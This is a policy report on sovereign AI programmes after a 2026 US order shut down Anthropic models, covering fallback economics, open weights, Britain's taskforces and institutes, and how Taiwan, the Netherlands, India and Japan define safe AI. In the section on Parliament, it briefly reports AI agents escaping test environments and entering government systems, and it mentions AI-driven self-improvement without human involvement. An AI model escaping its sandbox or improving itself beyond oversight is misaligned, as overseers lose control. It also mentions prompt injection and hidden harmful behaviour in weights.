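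Allies first asked for better treatment. On 14 June, a European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). At the G7 summit the next day, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models (The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*). The US government set up a trusted-partner programme for companies, but *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* (The Information) found little clarity about how it worked.

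Countries also discussed building more of their own models. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum* expected Seoul to speed up its national foundation model project. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) described proposals in India for a $5 billion annual fund, as well as calls to use open-source models instead. In July the European Commission published an action plan to improve Europe's ability to evaluate models and create regular channels for access to them.

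The shutdown gave governments a better argument for sovereignty programmes they had already decided on. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, notes that the Commission had presented its technology sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the order. That package targets about €422 billion of investment over a decade, much of it without confirmed financing. Britain's £500 million sovereign AI fund dates from April.

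### What a fallback is worth

A national model kept in case a country loses access to a foreign one is a kind of insurance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 5 percent chance of a cut-off that would cost the country $10 billion. The expected loss is $500 million a year, so a fallback that would prevent 40 percent of the loss is worth $200 million a year.

But the country may already have another fallback, such as open weights that it has downloaded. If those would save 35 percent of the loss, they are worth $175 million a year, and a new national model adds only $25 million. In general, the national model's added value is the chance of a cut-off, times the loss, times the extra share of the loss that it would save compared with the existing fallback. The table shows this value under different assumptions, with the loss fixed at $10 billion.

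| Invented assumptions | Yearly chance of cut-off | Saved by open weights | Saved by national model | Added value of national model ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 5% | 35% | 40% | 25 |
| Cut-off twice as likely | 10% | 35% | 40% | 50 |
| Much better national model | 5% | 35% | 60% | 125 |
| Outdated open weights | 5% | 20% | 40% | 100 |
| National model worse than open weights | 5% | 35% | 30% | 0 |

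The national model's value depends more on its quality here than on the chance of being cut off from foreign models. Making the model much better adds $100 million to its value, while doubling the chance of a cut-off adds $25 million.

Switzerland's Apertus took about 6 million GPU hours to train. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that cost $12 million, or roughly $14 million to $48 million including failed experiments but excluding salaries. A country could perhaps train a model of that size every year for the value in the basic case. But a 70-billion-parameter model is unlikely to beat the best open-weight models, so the last row of the table would apply.

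The invented $10 billion loss is also high. The loss should be the gap between the lost model and the next best one still available, and in June customers could switch to Opus 4.8 the same evening. They lost Fable 5 for less than three weeks. A $10 billion loss would require a longer order covering most American models, at a time when hospitals and companies depend on them more than they do now. Governments may reasonably pay more than the expected value to avoid a disaster, as homeowners do for fire insurance, but that reasoning applies to open weights as much as to a national model.

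### How good the fallback would be

About half of the government-backed language models whose construction is known are adaptations of open base models. Such a model is usually close to its base in general ability. It would remain available if foreign suppliers later cut off access, but so would the base, because the country has already downloaded the weights. As a fallback, the adapted model therefore adds little to the base, except in the language or field its developers trained it for.

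Open-weight models are now quite good. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, first among them on one independent index in early December. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* relays reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, though not what Mythos does. Britain's AI Security Institute found open models four to seven months behind. That lag matters for cyber defence because a defender may need the newest abilities while attackers already have them.

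The falling cost of AI makes it easier to protect ordinary work against the loss of a foreign model. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a question at 75 percent accuracy on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. If a translation service or benefits office needs a fixed level of ability, a cheap fallback model will soon reach it. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) found that AI-based public services could already run on an institution's own computers at modest cost. Falling costs also quickly reduce the advantage of an expensive national model.

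Buying chips is still part of the insurance, whichever model a government runs. At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 takes up a terabyte of memory, so a single copy needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and a national service would need many copies. Nolan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China together hold about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power.

Critics of relying on open weights worry most about future releases. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that nobody should count on companies to keep publishing weights. Governments may also restrict access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) discusses possible American restrictions on Chinese open models and advises countries to keep copies of weights they have lawfully obtained and the means to run them.

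China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempt technology already made public through open-source releases. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. If Beijing adopts the draft as written, a country could keep using the Kimi weights it has, but would be less certain of getting the next version.

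How far a government can trust the weights also depends on their use. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building a fully open AI search system, gives the example of a Chinese model that denies the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. The model would be unfit to teach history but could still be useful for repairing code, and further training might correct the denial. If testers discover a serious danger, the problem is harder, because nobody can do to every downloaded copy what Anthropic did to Fable 5 in an evening.

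### Several suppliers, or a guarantee from one

Businesses ordinarily manage this kind of risk by buying from more than one supplier. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats models as infrastructure, which no sensible operator would buy from a single source. Suppose two equally good suppliers each have an independent 5 percent chance of being cut off in a given year. The chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25 percent, which lowers the expected loss in the invented example from $500 million to at most $25 million.

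A government that relies on two American suppliers could lose both through a single order from Washington. In June the US government was restricting Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time. The second supplier therefore has to be in another jurisdiction, and China is the only other country with several models near the frontier. Many governments would not send their data to a Chinese company, but they could run a Chinese model on their own machines or accept a weaker model from Mistral.

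Governments could also seek guaranteed access to foreign models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Science Media Center, in comments The Decoder collected, that Europe will not be able to build competitors to Mythos or Fable 5. He proposes securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that Korean experts urge their country to use its position in the chip supply chain as similar leverage, and to develop a domestic model as well.

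A guarantee of continued access to American models has to come from the US government, and so far allies have only discussed one. A contract with a company would not be enough, since Anthropic could not have honoured one in June without breaking American law. Local data centres would not be enough either. The French AI and Digital Council, which wants Europe to build frontier models, concedes that hosting American services on French soil would not prevent a cut-off. The German Marshall Fund's analysis proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access, and notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control parts of the semiconductor supply chain that any effective export regime would need.

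Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, express the choice between independence and cooperation as an optimisation problem. A planner chooses a level of openness, O, from 0 for self-sufficiency to 1 for full participation in international networks. Openness brings benefits of g ln(1 + kO), which grow more and more slowly, and an exposure cost of pO. The planner gives a weight of α to sovereignty and 1 − α to the benefits of openness, and λ measures sensitivity to risk. At the best level, a little more openness adds as much benefit as cost:

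(1 − α)gk / (1 + kO) = λp, so O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k.

With the invented values α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 4 and λp = 0.5, the best level of openness is 0.75. If a shock such as the June shutdown doubles λp, the best level falls to 0.25, which is still short of isolation. Nobody has measured these parameters, and a single number for openness doesn't show which partners a country depends on. A country that spreads its purchases across jurisdictions can lower p without becoming less open.

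Several European researchers disagree with Röttger. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own capable models because the United States can switch its models off at any time, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment along the lines of Airbus. Skill at building models could also improve a country's bargaining position, a benefit that insurance calculations leave out. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that Mistral has fallen far behind and that Europe lacks large data centres and the electricity to run them. A joint European model would at least spread the cost over many countries, and its total insurance value would be the sum of the value of access to each country.

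### Secret work, small languages and domestic industry

Ministries that handle classified material need control over where a model runs, even when supply is secure, because they cannot send secrets to a foreign company's servers. They can meet that need by running any open model on a closed government network, whoever trained it. Training their own model helps with the narrower risk that someone has hidden harmful behaviour in the weights where tests will not find it. Reducing that risk may justify the expense for weapons or intelligence work.

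Even a domestic supplier may restrict how a government uses its model. Kahn reports that the Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to allow use for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic, an American company, sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. After Anthropic refused the terms, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, and the company is challenging that decision in court. A publicly funded developer could have the same dispute with its own ministry unless the funding contract specified the permitted uses.

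In the language argument, "reliable" has its engineering sense. A model learns mostly from the languages with the most text, and software designed around English often splits text in other languages into more tokens, so the same sentence costs more to process. Companies would earn little from fixing this for small language communities. Domestic models do not always do better, however. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) tested ten models in the main languages of six countries and found cases in which domestic models were significantly less accurate than foreign ones. A government could instead pay for high-quality text, recordings and tests in its language and publish them for every developer to use. If companies still ignored the language, the government could use the same data to adapt an open model.

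Industrial policy gives a government reason to fund a company even if its model is never the best fallback. Under what economists call the infant-industry argument, a new industry may need temporary support while it learns to compete. The argument usually requires that the industry eventually survive without help and that its later benefits exceed the cost of the support. People who argue for such support often have a stake in it. The Next Web's *Anthropic curbs make the case for sovereign AI, Upstage chief says* notes that Upstage, a Korean developer whose head said the shutdown supports the case for sovereign AI, would profit if South Korea chose to run on domestic models.

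A subsidised developer also needs customers. The French council considers Europe's efforts to build demand too weak and recommends preferring European suppliers in public procurement. According to Nolan, the Commission's June proposals apply a strong sovereignty standard to only about 10 percent of cloud contracts and leave the rest open to all suppliers.

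## Britain's fund for safe and reliable models, 2023 to 2026

Britain has acted on both the safety argument and the dependence argument. In April 2023 the government created a fund to build the country's own capability in foundation models and make them "safe and reliable". Just over six months later, the body that held the money had become an institute for testing private companies' models. From 2025 the government used a larger fund to build domestic capability again, mainly to make Britain less dependent on foreign technology. Ministers promised safety at most of these stages, but they meant different things by it.

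### The announcement of April 2023

On 24 April 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gives the taskforce's purpose as "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models". The money came on top of about £900 million for a new supercomputer and other computing for research. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, the small unit that secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and it likewise reported directly to the prime minister.

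Ministers put economic growth first among their reasons for the fund. They cited research suggesting that broad adoption of foundation models could triple national productivity growth, and a forecast that the technology would raise global GDP by 7 percent over a decade. They also wanted better public services, including faster diagnoses in hospitals and less routine work for teachers. They expected to launch the first pilots within six months.

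Sovereignty was part of this second reason. The government put the word "sovereign" in quotation marks and said that national capability would let public services benefit from AI. Nobody quoted in the announcement mentioned the risk of a foreign supplier cutting off Britain's access, which became the main argument for sovereign AI three years later.

Donelan said that safe and reliable systems would give the public and businesses the confidence to adopt AI, though surveys offer only weak support for this argument. The government also hoped to gain international standing by making Britain a "global standard bearer for AI safety".

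The announcement does not define "safe" or "reliable". In different places it applies the words to foundation models, to the use of AI across the economy, and to the country's capability, which was to have safety and reliability "at its core". Testers can check a model, or its use in a particular hospital or school, but it is hard to say what test a national capability could pass or fail.

The government referred to its white paper on AI regulation, published a month earlier, for its general approach. The white paper's first principle grouped safety with security and robustness, and left existing regulators to work out what that required in their own sectors. This may suit a medical device, which has one regulator and one purpose, but it gave the taskforce no standard for a general-purpose model. The taskforce changed direction before it published a technical specification.

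The government planned to invest the £100 million in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", but did not promise to train a British model. The plan could have meant training one, renting computing or buying software from British companies. At the prices assumed earlier for Switzerland's Apertus, the money would have covered the computing for a model of that size at least twice. It would not have kept Britain at the frontier for long, because the whole fund was worth roughly the cost of training one frontier model. That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

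### From building to testing

The taskforce had visibly changed direction within eight weeks. On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of the annual State of AI report, to chair it. In April he had warned in the Financial Times about companies racing to build "God-like AI". The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* still uses the phrase "safe and reliable", but it omits the word "sovereign", the public-service pilots and the procurement money. The taskforce's main job for the coming months was now safety research ahead of an international summit Britain would host that autumn.

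Private developers had also promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models, so that it could develop better tests. Sunak had named the companies six days earlier as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. As a precaution, Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that made foundation models or safety tools for them, because he would be judging those companies' products.

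Hogarth's own reason was that AI safety had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated". This supports funding research at least as much as funding a model.

In September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, to reflect its work on the risks of the most capable systems. In its first progress report that month, Hogarth described the mission as building a team inside government that could evaluate those risks. For example, a model that wrote software well might help with cyberattacks, and one that understood biology well might help someone make a weapon. When he arrived in June, he found one frontier AI researcher working full-time in the department. The report, and another at the end of October, measured the taskforce's progress by the researchers it had hired, their combined years of experience, and its partnerships with outside testing organisations,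 and did not list training a British model among its achievements.

Sunak made the political case for testing in a speech on 26 October. He said that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". A week later, at the summit at Bletchley Park, he launched the AI Safety Institute, which took over the taskforce's safety work. The taskforce's other work, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British AI capability, stayed with the science and technology department as ordinary policy work. The April announcement had covered both, but the safety work had most of the staff and attention.

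Testing was arguably the better use of £100 million, because the institute could examine the models that most British people used. The government also gained access to those models without spending hundreds of millions on a rival model, though this access depended on the companies' continued agreement.

The institute grew out of a fund for safe models, but it was sensibly cautious about the word "safe". Early in 2024 it explained that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that it did not aim to declare any system safe, because the science of testing was too young.

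Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Several of these risks are safety problems in engineering terms. The institute had concentrated on such dangers from the start, so the renaming changed its description more than its day-to-day testing.

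### The return to building

The government returned to building AI as part of its industrial policy. In January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan by Matt Clifford. Clifford, who had advised Sunak on setting up the 2023 taskforce, recommended a new unit to work with private companies to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI, and ministers created the Sovereign AI Unit. They later allocated it up to £500 million, five times the taskforce's original budget, and it launched as an investment fund in April 2026.

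The unit invests in companies and does not train models itself. Those companies can also use the AI Research Resource, the state's group of AI supercomputers. In June 2026 the government doubled the computing power available to them there. Either kind of support could carry safety conditions, but the declared purpose of both is to help British companies grow.

Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, reports that Cosine, a British start-up about three years old, presented plans at London Tech Week on 8 June to train a frontier model called Lumen Sovereign. Eleven organisations, including BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, had signed memorandums of understanding to help design it. Constantin attributes their interest to worry about relying increasingly on AI that American companies build, own and control. They want a model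 that is reliable in the sense that its supply is assured. A memorandum of understanding does not usually commit the signatory to buy anything, so the signatures are better evidence of interest than of demand.

Cosine intends to train the model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 chips. Researchers across the country share the machine, so Cosine is unlikely to have all of it. Even the whole machine has only a third more chips than the Swiss team used for Apertus, and they are the same type. Better training methods or an open base model could make up for some of the shortage, but without them Cosine's resources fall short of its ambition to build a "frontier" model.

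### The AI Hardware Plan

On the same day, 8 June, technology secretary Liz Kendall announced £1.1 billion for the chips and computers on which AI runs. The plan came four days before the US order that shut down Anthropic's newest models, so it was not a response to that order. The plan's origins go back at least a year. In July 2025 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister on science, sent ministers the six recommendations that appear in its *Building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025). Kendall also promised plans for sovereign AI in a speech about a month before the launch.

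DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes the total as a mixture of public and private investment. Its main items are these:

| Item | Amount (£ million) |
|---|---|
| National AI supercomputer, including 400 for specialised chips | 750 |
| Venture fund for hardware companies, from the British Business Bank | up to 150 |
| Development and testing of new AI hardware | 120 |
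| Training for engineers and chip designers | 80 |
| Research on hardware security | 18 |

None of this pays directly for a model, although developers will be able to train and run models on the new supercomputer, which the government expects to have working in 2030.

In the plan's executive summary, the department argues that secure hardware is critical to "safe and trustworthy adoption at scale". Its specific concern is flaws in how a computer handles memory, which can let an attacker read data or take control of the machine. Chip designers can remove some of these flaws in the hardware. This kind of security would protect the computer on which a model runs, but it would not stop the model from giving dangerous advice. The dedicated research programme accounts for about 1.6 percent of the money in the table.

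The department writes about resilience and security of supply but does not use the word "reliable" in the summary. It refers readers to the government's separate work on "AI models, safety and adoption" for everything else, which is reasonable for a plan about chips. The largest of Britain's sovereign AI announcements in this period therefore did not cover model safety.

The chip purchases show how a government can turn a vague aim into a testable requirement. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* explains that £150 million of the money will go into an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that nobody yet sells. The government and the industry agree technical specifications beforehand, and a company gets paid only if its chip meets them. A ministry could buy a model on similar terms, for example by promising to pay for one that answers a fixed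 set of questions about benefits with no more than a stated rate of harmful errors. These terms would be harder to specify than a chip's speed because users can ask a model anything, but they would need to cover only the tasks the ministry planned to use the model for. The 2023 taskforce could have tried this with its procurement money for public services.

The supercomputers also show how long it can take to deliver what a government announces. Most of the £900 million mentioned in April 2023 was for a very large machine, which the government later decided to put in Edinburgh. Labour shelved the project in August 2024, saying the previous government had not funded it, and revived it in 2025 with £750 million. In June 2026 the government was still preparing to invite bids.

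### A new prime minister and a new taskforce

Andy Burnham replaced his Labour colleague Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and soon abolished the department that had written the Hardware Plan. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) describes how the department's duties went to the Cabinet Office and two other departments. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, according to its own *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July 2026.

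Two days later Burnham appointed Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, to chair a new AI Taskforce. It has the same inspiration as Sunak's taskforce, and its chair also reports directly to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gives its remit as transforming public services and increasing growth, the first two reasons given for the 2023 taskforce. The announcement does not use the words "safe" or "reliable".

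The AI Security Institute remains responsible for safety and now belongs to the same central office as the new taskforce. This brings its findings closer to the prime minister, but it also places the people who test AI beside the people whose success depends on wider use of it. That is a milder version of the conflict of interest that led the United States to break up its Atomic Energy Commission. The October package still gave the institute twice as much new money as the Sovereign AI fund received.

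### Advice to build a British model

The Council for Science and Technology wrote about the subject again in July, this time to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in a letter the government published on 19 October. Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*, describes the council's main fear as an economic one, that Britain might pay for AI without being able to shape it. The council asked ministers to decide where the country needs its own capability and where dependence is acceptable. It also wanted a map of Britain's AI infrastructure, a single official to coordinate investment, and better skills, research and access to data.

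EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* reports that the council defines AI sovereignty in terms of having enough influence, and that it wants trusted access to the leading models and investment in public trust. The council did not recommend cutting Britain off from foreign suppliers. A country could have enough influence without training a model, for example by being good at testing models or by supplying a part that everyone needs.

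The recommendation most directly related to reliability is to try out British models in public services, including healthcare and national security. "Reliable" needs a definite task and setting, and a trial would provide both. For example, a hospital could test a British model and a foreign one on the same discharge letters, count each model's errors, and see how many would have harmed a patient. Trials could also become promotion, particularly if ministers selected British models for them and had already announced that the models would succeed. The council suggested reserving time on the national supercomputers for this work.

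It also suggested that ministers consider an open-source British model proposed by the Alan Turing Institute. In November the institute published a roadmap for an open-weight model by late 2027. The institute's chairman, Doug Gurr, had welcomed the taskforce in April 2023 and spoken of "safe, reliable, trustworthy and ethical" AI. If the institute keeps to its date, a British public model would arrive more than four years after that announcement. The new national supercomputer will come too late to train it, so the developers would have to share existing machines with companies such as Cosine or rent commercial ones.

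### Parliament asks for legal duties

While advisers discussed how to build a model, members of Parliament asked why there were no rules for the models already in use. Labour had promised in 2024 to put binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful models, but by late 2026 it had not done so. On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for new legislation covering the whole AI supply chain and for a single regulator able to enforce it (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

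In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made more detailed proposals about frontier models in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praises the AI Security Institute but points out that the institute is not a regulator. Companies cooperate voluntarily, so the institute has no guarantee that they will show it new models before release or tell it about accidents. If the institute considers a model dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer can go ahead.

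The committee listed ten gaps in British rules, the first being that they did not define acceptable harm or set thresholds for risk. Sunak's government had promised safe models three and a half years earlier without saying how much risk a safe model could carry. The committee thought the government should decide this with advice from scientists and answer to Parliament for the decision. Its other proposals include compulsory access to models for testing, independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reports and a power to halt deployment, and it suggested a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

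Like Donelan in 2023, the committee made trust a large part of its justification, arguing that Britain would get the economic benefits of AI only if people trusted it. It estimated those benefits at up to £38 billion of additional output a year. But the committee wants legal obligations, whereas Donelan offered public investment. The committee could also point to actual failures, including AI agents that had escaped from test environments and got into government systems.

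The advice to build and the advice to regulate could conflict over open weights. The committee asked for stronger safeguards before an "irreversible release", and releasing the Turing Institute's proposed model with open weights would be irreversible. Strict rules might delay the model or add to its cost, although they should be easier to meet for a small model with weak hacking and biological abilities than for a frontier model.

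British law would also have most force over British developers. The committee acknowledged that American and Chinese companies, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction, make most of the leading models. Parliament could still set conditions for selling their services in Britain, but not for weights already downloaded. This is a modest safety reason for developing models in Britain, since a regulator could demand training records and testing access far more easily from a British developer than from a foreign developer such as Moonshot AI.

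Burnham took up some of the committee's concerns on 30 November, when senior MPs questioned him. He called for countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). In a letter he had just received, the AI Security Institute (2026) said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development (quoted in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute considered it highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually improve itself without human involvement.

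Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, had asked Burnham about this danger. Losing control of a self-improving system is very different from the problems of the 2023 hospital and school pilots. A model could work very reliably in a hospital while its developer used it to build a successor that nobody understood. Byrne's committee wants a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency.

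## What other governments' programme documents mean by "safe" and "reliable"

Britain announced its fund for "safe and reliable" models without defining either word, and most other governments that fund models have been just as vague. Their documents still show what officials wanted, because they describe the data, answers and suppliers in more detail than they define such words. Taiwan's government mainly wants a model that is accurate about Taiwan. The Dutch government wants one whose developers had permission to use their training data. American and Chinese officials have written rules about political content that apply to models regardless of who funded them.

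### What makes a model trustworthy in Taiwan

Taiwan's science ministry, the National Science and Technology Council, started the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE) in April 2023. Reports of its budget differ about tenfold. Taiwan News gives NT$230 million ($7.4 million), but the Taipei Times (2023) reported NT$2 billion to NT$3 billion after a ministerial news conference. The smaller figure is more likely, because Chinese speakers count large sums in units of 100 million, which translators can easily mistake for billions, and the project had only six full-time engineers in its first phase.

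Official descriptions of TAIDE hardly explain "trustworthy". *Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE)*, a government policy text on Keelung Prison's website, uses the word only in the project's name. According to the text, TAIDE will offer Taiwanese features and traditional Chinese characters, and will help users write articles, letters and summaries and translate between Chinese and English.

*Industry, government and academia gathered to witness the release* (2023), from the national supercomputing centre, NCHC, reports that in June 2023 the science minister, Wu Tsung-Tsong, wanted a model that would work "within ethical guidelines" and write as most Taiwanese do. He expected the model to be able to block inappropriate responses by the end of the year. The digital ministry would evaluate the models' trustworthiness. The centre's follow-up, *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024),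 lists preventing inappropriate responses among the models' abilities but does not explain which responses are inappropriate. It also reports that after Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, the team finished a TAIDE version in four days.

The project's purpose is much clearer than the meaning of its adjective. TAIDE slides on a ministry website describe a model tuned for Taiwanese knowledge, culture and values, and list "Taiwan value alignment" as a task. OCAC News describes the aim as providing correct and comprehensive information about Taiwan. Chavez adds that the government wanted an alternative to Chinese chatbots, which Chinese law requires to follow "core socialist" values. The science council told the Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates official failings, that by its estimate traditional Chinese made up less than 0.1 percent of the training data in OpenAI's models.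 The Control Yuan warns in its investigation report (*調查報告*) that Taiwanese vocabulary, images and values could disappear if the country relied on models trained on the data of stronger cultures.

Taiwan's official definitions of "safe" and "reliable" are in a separate document about AI products in general. The Administration for Digital Industries (數位發展部數位產業署) published this draft evaluation guideline, *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)*, in March 2024. The guideline defines ten qualities. Safety concerns how developers assess and respond to malfunctions, so that a product does not harm people, property or the environment. This is close to the engineering definition. Reliability means that a model keeps performing well despite noise, interference and unexpected conditions, which engineers would usually call robustness.

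The guideline sets tests for only five of the ten qualities, and safety is not among them. The agency explains that assessors usually check safety under regulations and in physical settings such as factories and roads, which is little help with a chatbot. It proposes three tests of reliability:

- Testers write a short article around chosen Taiwanese words, ask the model for the keywords, and check that they match.
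- The model writes the article itself from a given word and then has to extract that word as the keyword.
- Testers misspell a word or scramble its characters, ask the model to translate the sentence, and check whether the keyword survives.

These are sensible checks for an office assistant, but a model could pass all three and still invent a law or a drug dose. The accuracy test matches its definition less closely, because the guideline defines accuracy as closeness to the true result, but testers check whether the model uses Taiwanese vocabulary. A false sentence would therefore pass if it were written in perfect Taiwanese Mandarin.

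The remaining tests check for leaked identity and credit card numbers, for answers that change when testers swap a person's race, religion or political views, and for vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The agency sets no pass mark for any test. It recommends the tests only for high-risk language models, and it follows the draft EU AI Act in classing chatbots as limited risk. The developer of an ordinary chatbot could therefore skip the tests and still comply with the voluntary guideline.

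Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, said TAIDE was already in the digital ministry's pilot, which tested "specifically for accuracy". By August 2026 the ministry's AI Evaluation Center had assessed 163 language models, according to Taiwan News. The current minister, Lin Yi-ching, named three criteria: understanding traditional Chinese, understanding Taiwanese society, and alignment with Taiwan's values. Companies now advertise their scores. Wang, in *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5*, reports that APMIC announced first place on the centre's "Taiwan values" measure in May.

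Taiwan's legislators made a similar connection in the general AI law they passed in December 2025. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* lists a safe environment for using AI and the protection of national cultural values among the law's aims.

### Lawful data and openness in Europe

The Dutch economic affairs ministry provided €13.5 million for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model trained from scratch. The non-profit organisations TNO (a research institute), SURF (an academic computing cooperative) and the Netherlands Forensic Institute are building it. At the launch, TNO promised "transparent, fair and verifiable use of AI" that followed Dutch and European values and respected the ownership of data (*The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model*, 2023). TNO now lists the model's values as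 "trustworthy, transparent, reciprocal and sovereign".

The developers have made the promise about data the most concrete. Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026), from the Dutch government, explains that they trained the model only on data they had explicit permission to use. Dutch news publishers agreed to supply articles, which TNO expected to double the amount of high-quality Dutch text. In return, the publishers will be paid when the model comes out, and the developers agreed to strict measures to stop anyone extracting the articles from it (TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025)).

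An auditor could check this meaning of "trustworthy" quite easily by sampling the training documents and asking for evidence of permission to use each one. This would not test the model's answers, since a model trained entirely on licensed newspapers can still give dangerous medical advice.

Supporters have sometimes claimed more for GPT-NL than lawful training data or published weights can guarantee. CIO Platform's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026) quotes a description of it as the only language model that complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. But the GDPR also covers what a hospital or council does with personal data when it uses the model, so lawful training data alone doesn't ensure compliance. The trade publication Computable reported that everyone would be able to see how the AI reaches its conclusions. Publishing the software and weights helps researchers investigate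 this, but nobody can read a model's reasons directly from billions of numbers.

The European consortium OpenEuroLLM emphasizes openness most. The EU's Digital Europe Programme provides about €20.6 million of its €37.4 million budget. At the project's start in February 2025, its members promised open models that would comply with European regulation, reflect European values and strengthen digital sovereignty. They have since released Prelude 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026) reports that they published the weights, the training code, the logs and much of the training data so that researchers can check how the model learned. This makes outside safety research much easier, but it is not a safety standard, because an open model can still behave badly.

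### Safety as a separate programme in India and Japan

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion. One of its seven parts, the IndiaAI Innovation Centre, develops domestic foundation models, and another is called "Safe and Trusted AI". The original budget allocated 19.7 billion rupees to the Innovation Centre and 205 million, about 0.2 percent of the total, to Safe and Trusted AI. Developers may also spend some of their own funding on safety, so 205 million rupees is a minimum for safety spending.

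The cabinet did not define "safe" or "trusted". It said the safety programme would pay for responsible AI projects, including Indian tools, governance frameworks and self-assessment checklists for innovators. The projects chosen since then include work on reducing bias, detecting deepfakes, auditing algorithms and testing language models for security weaknesses. These choices imply a fairly broad idea of safety that covers both harmful outputs and cyberattacks. But the cabinet's description does not require the mission's own models to pass a test, and the checklists rely on developers to assess their own work.

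Japan's AI Safety Institute supports the government with research and evaluation methods. Its *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) explicitly defines AI safety as a state that maintains safety and fairness to reduce social risks, privacy to prevent misuse of personal information, security against weaknesses and attacks, and transparency. Social risks include physical, psychological and economic ones. "Safety" is thus one component of "AI safety", which covers most of what NIST calls trustworthiness.

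AISI also helps developers apply the definition. It publishes guides to evaluation and red teaming, and in September 2025 it released the code and test data of an evaluation tool for anyone to use or adapt. It has about 30 staff, compared with roughly 200 at the British institute.

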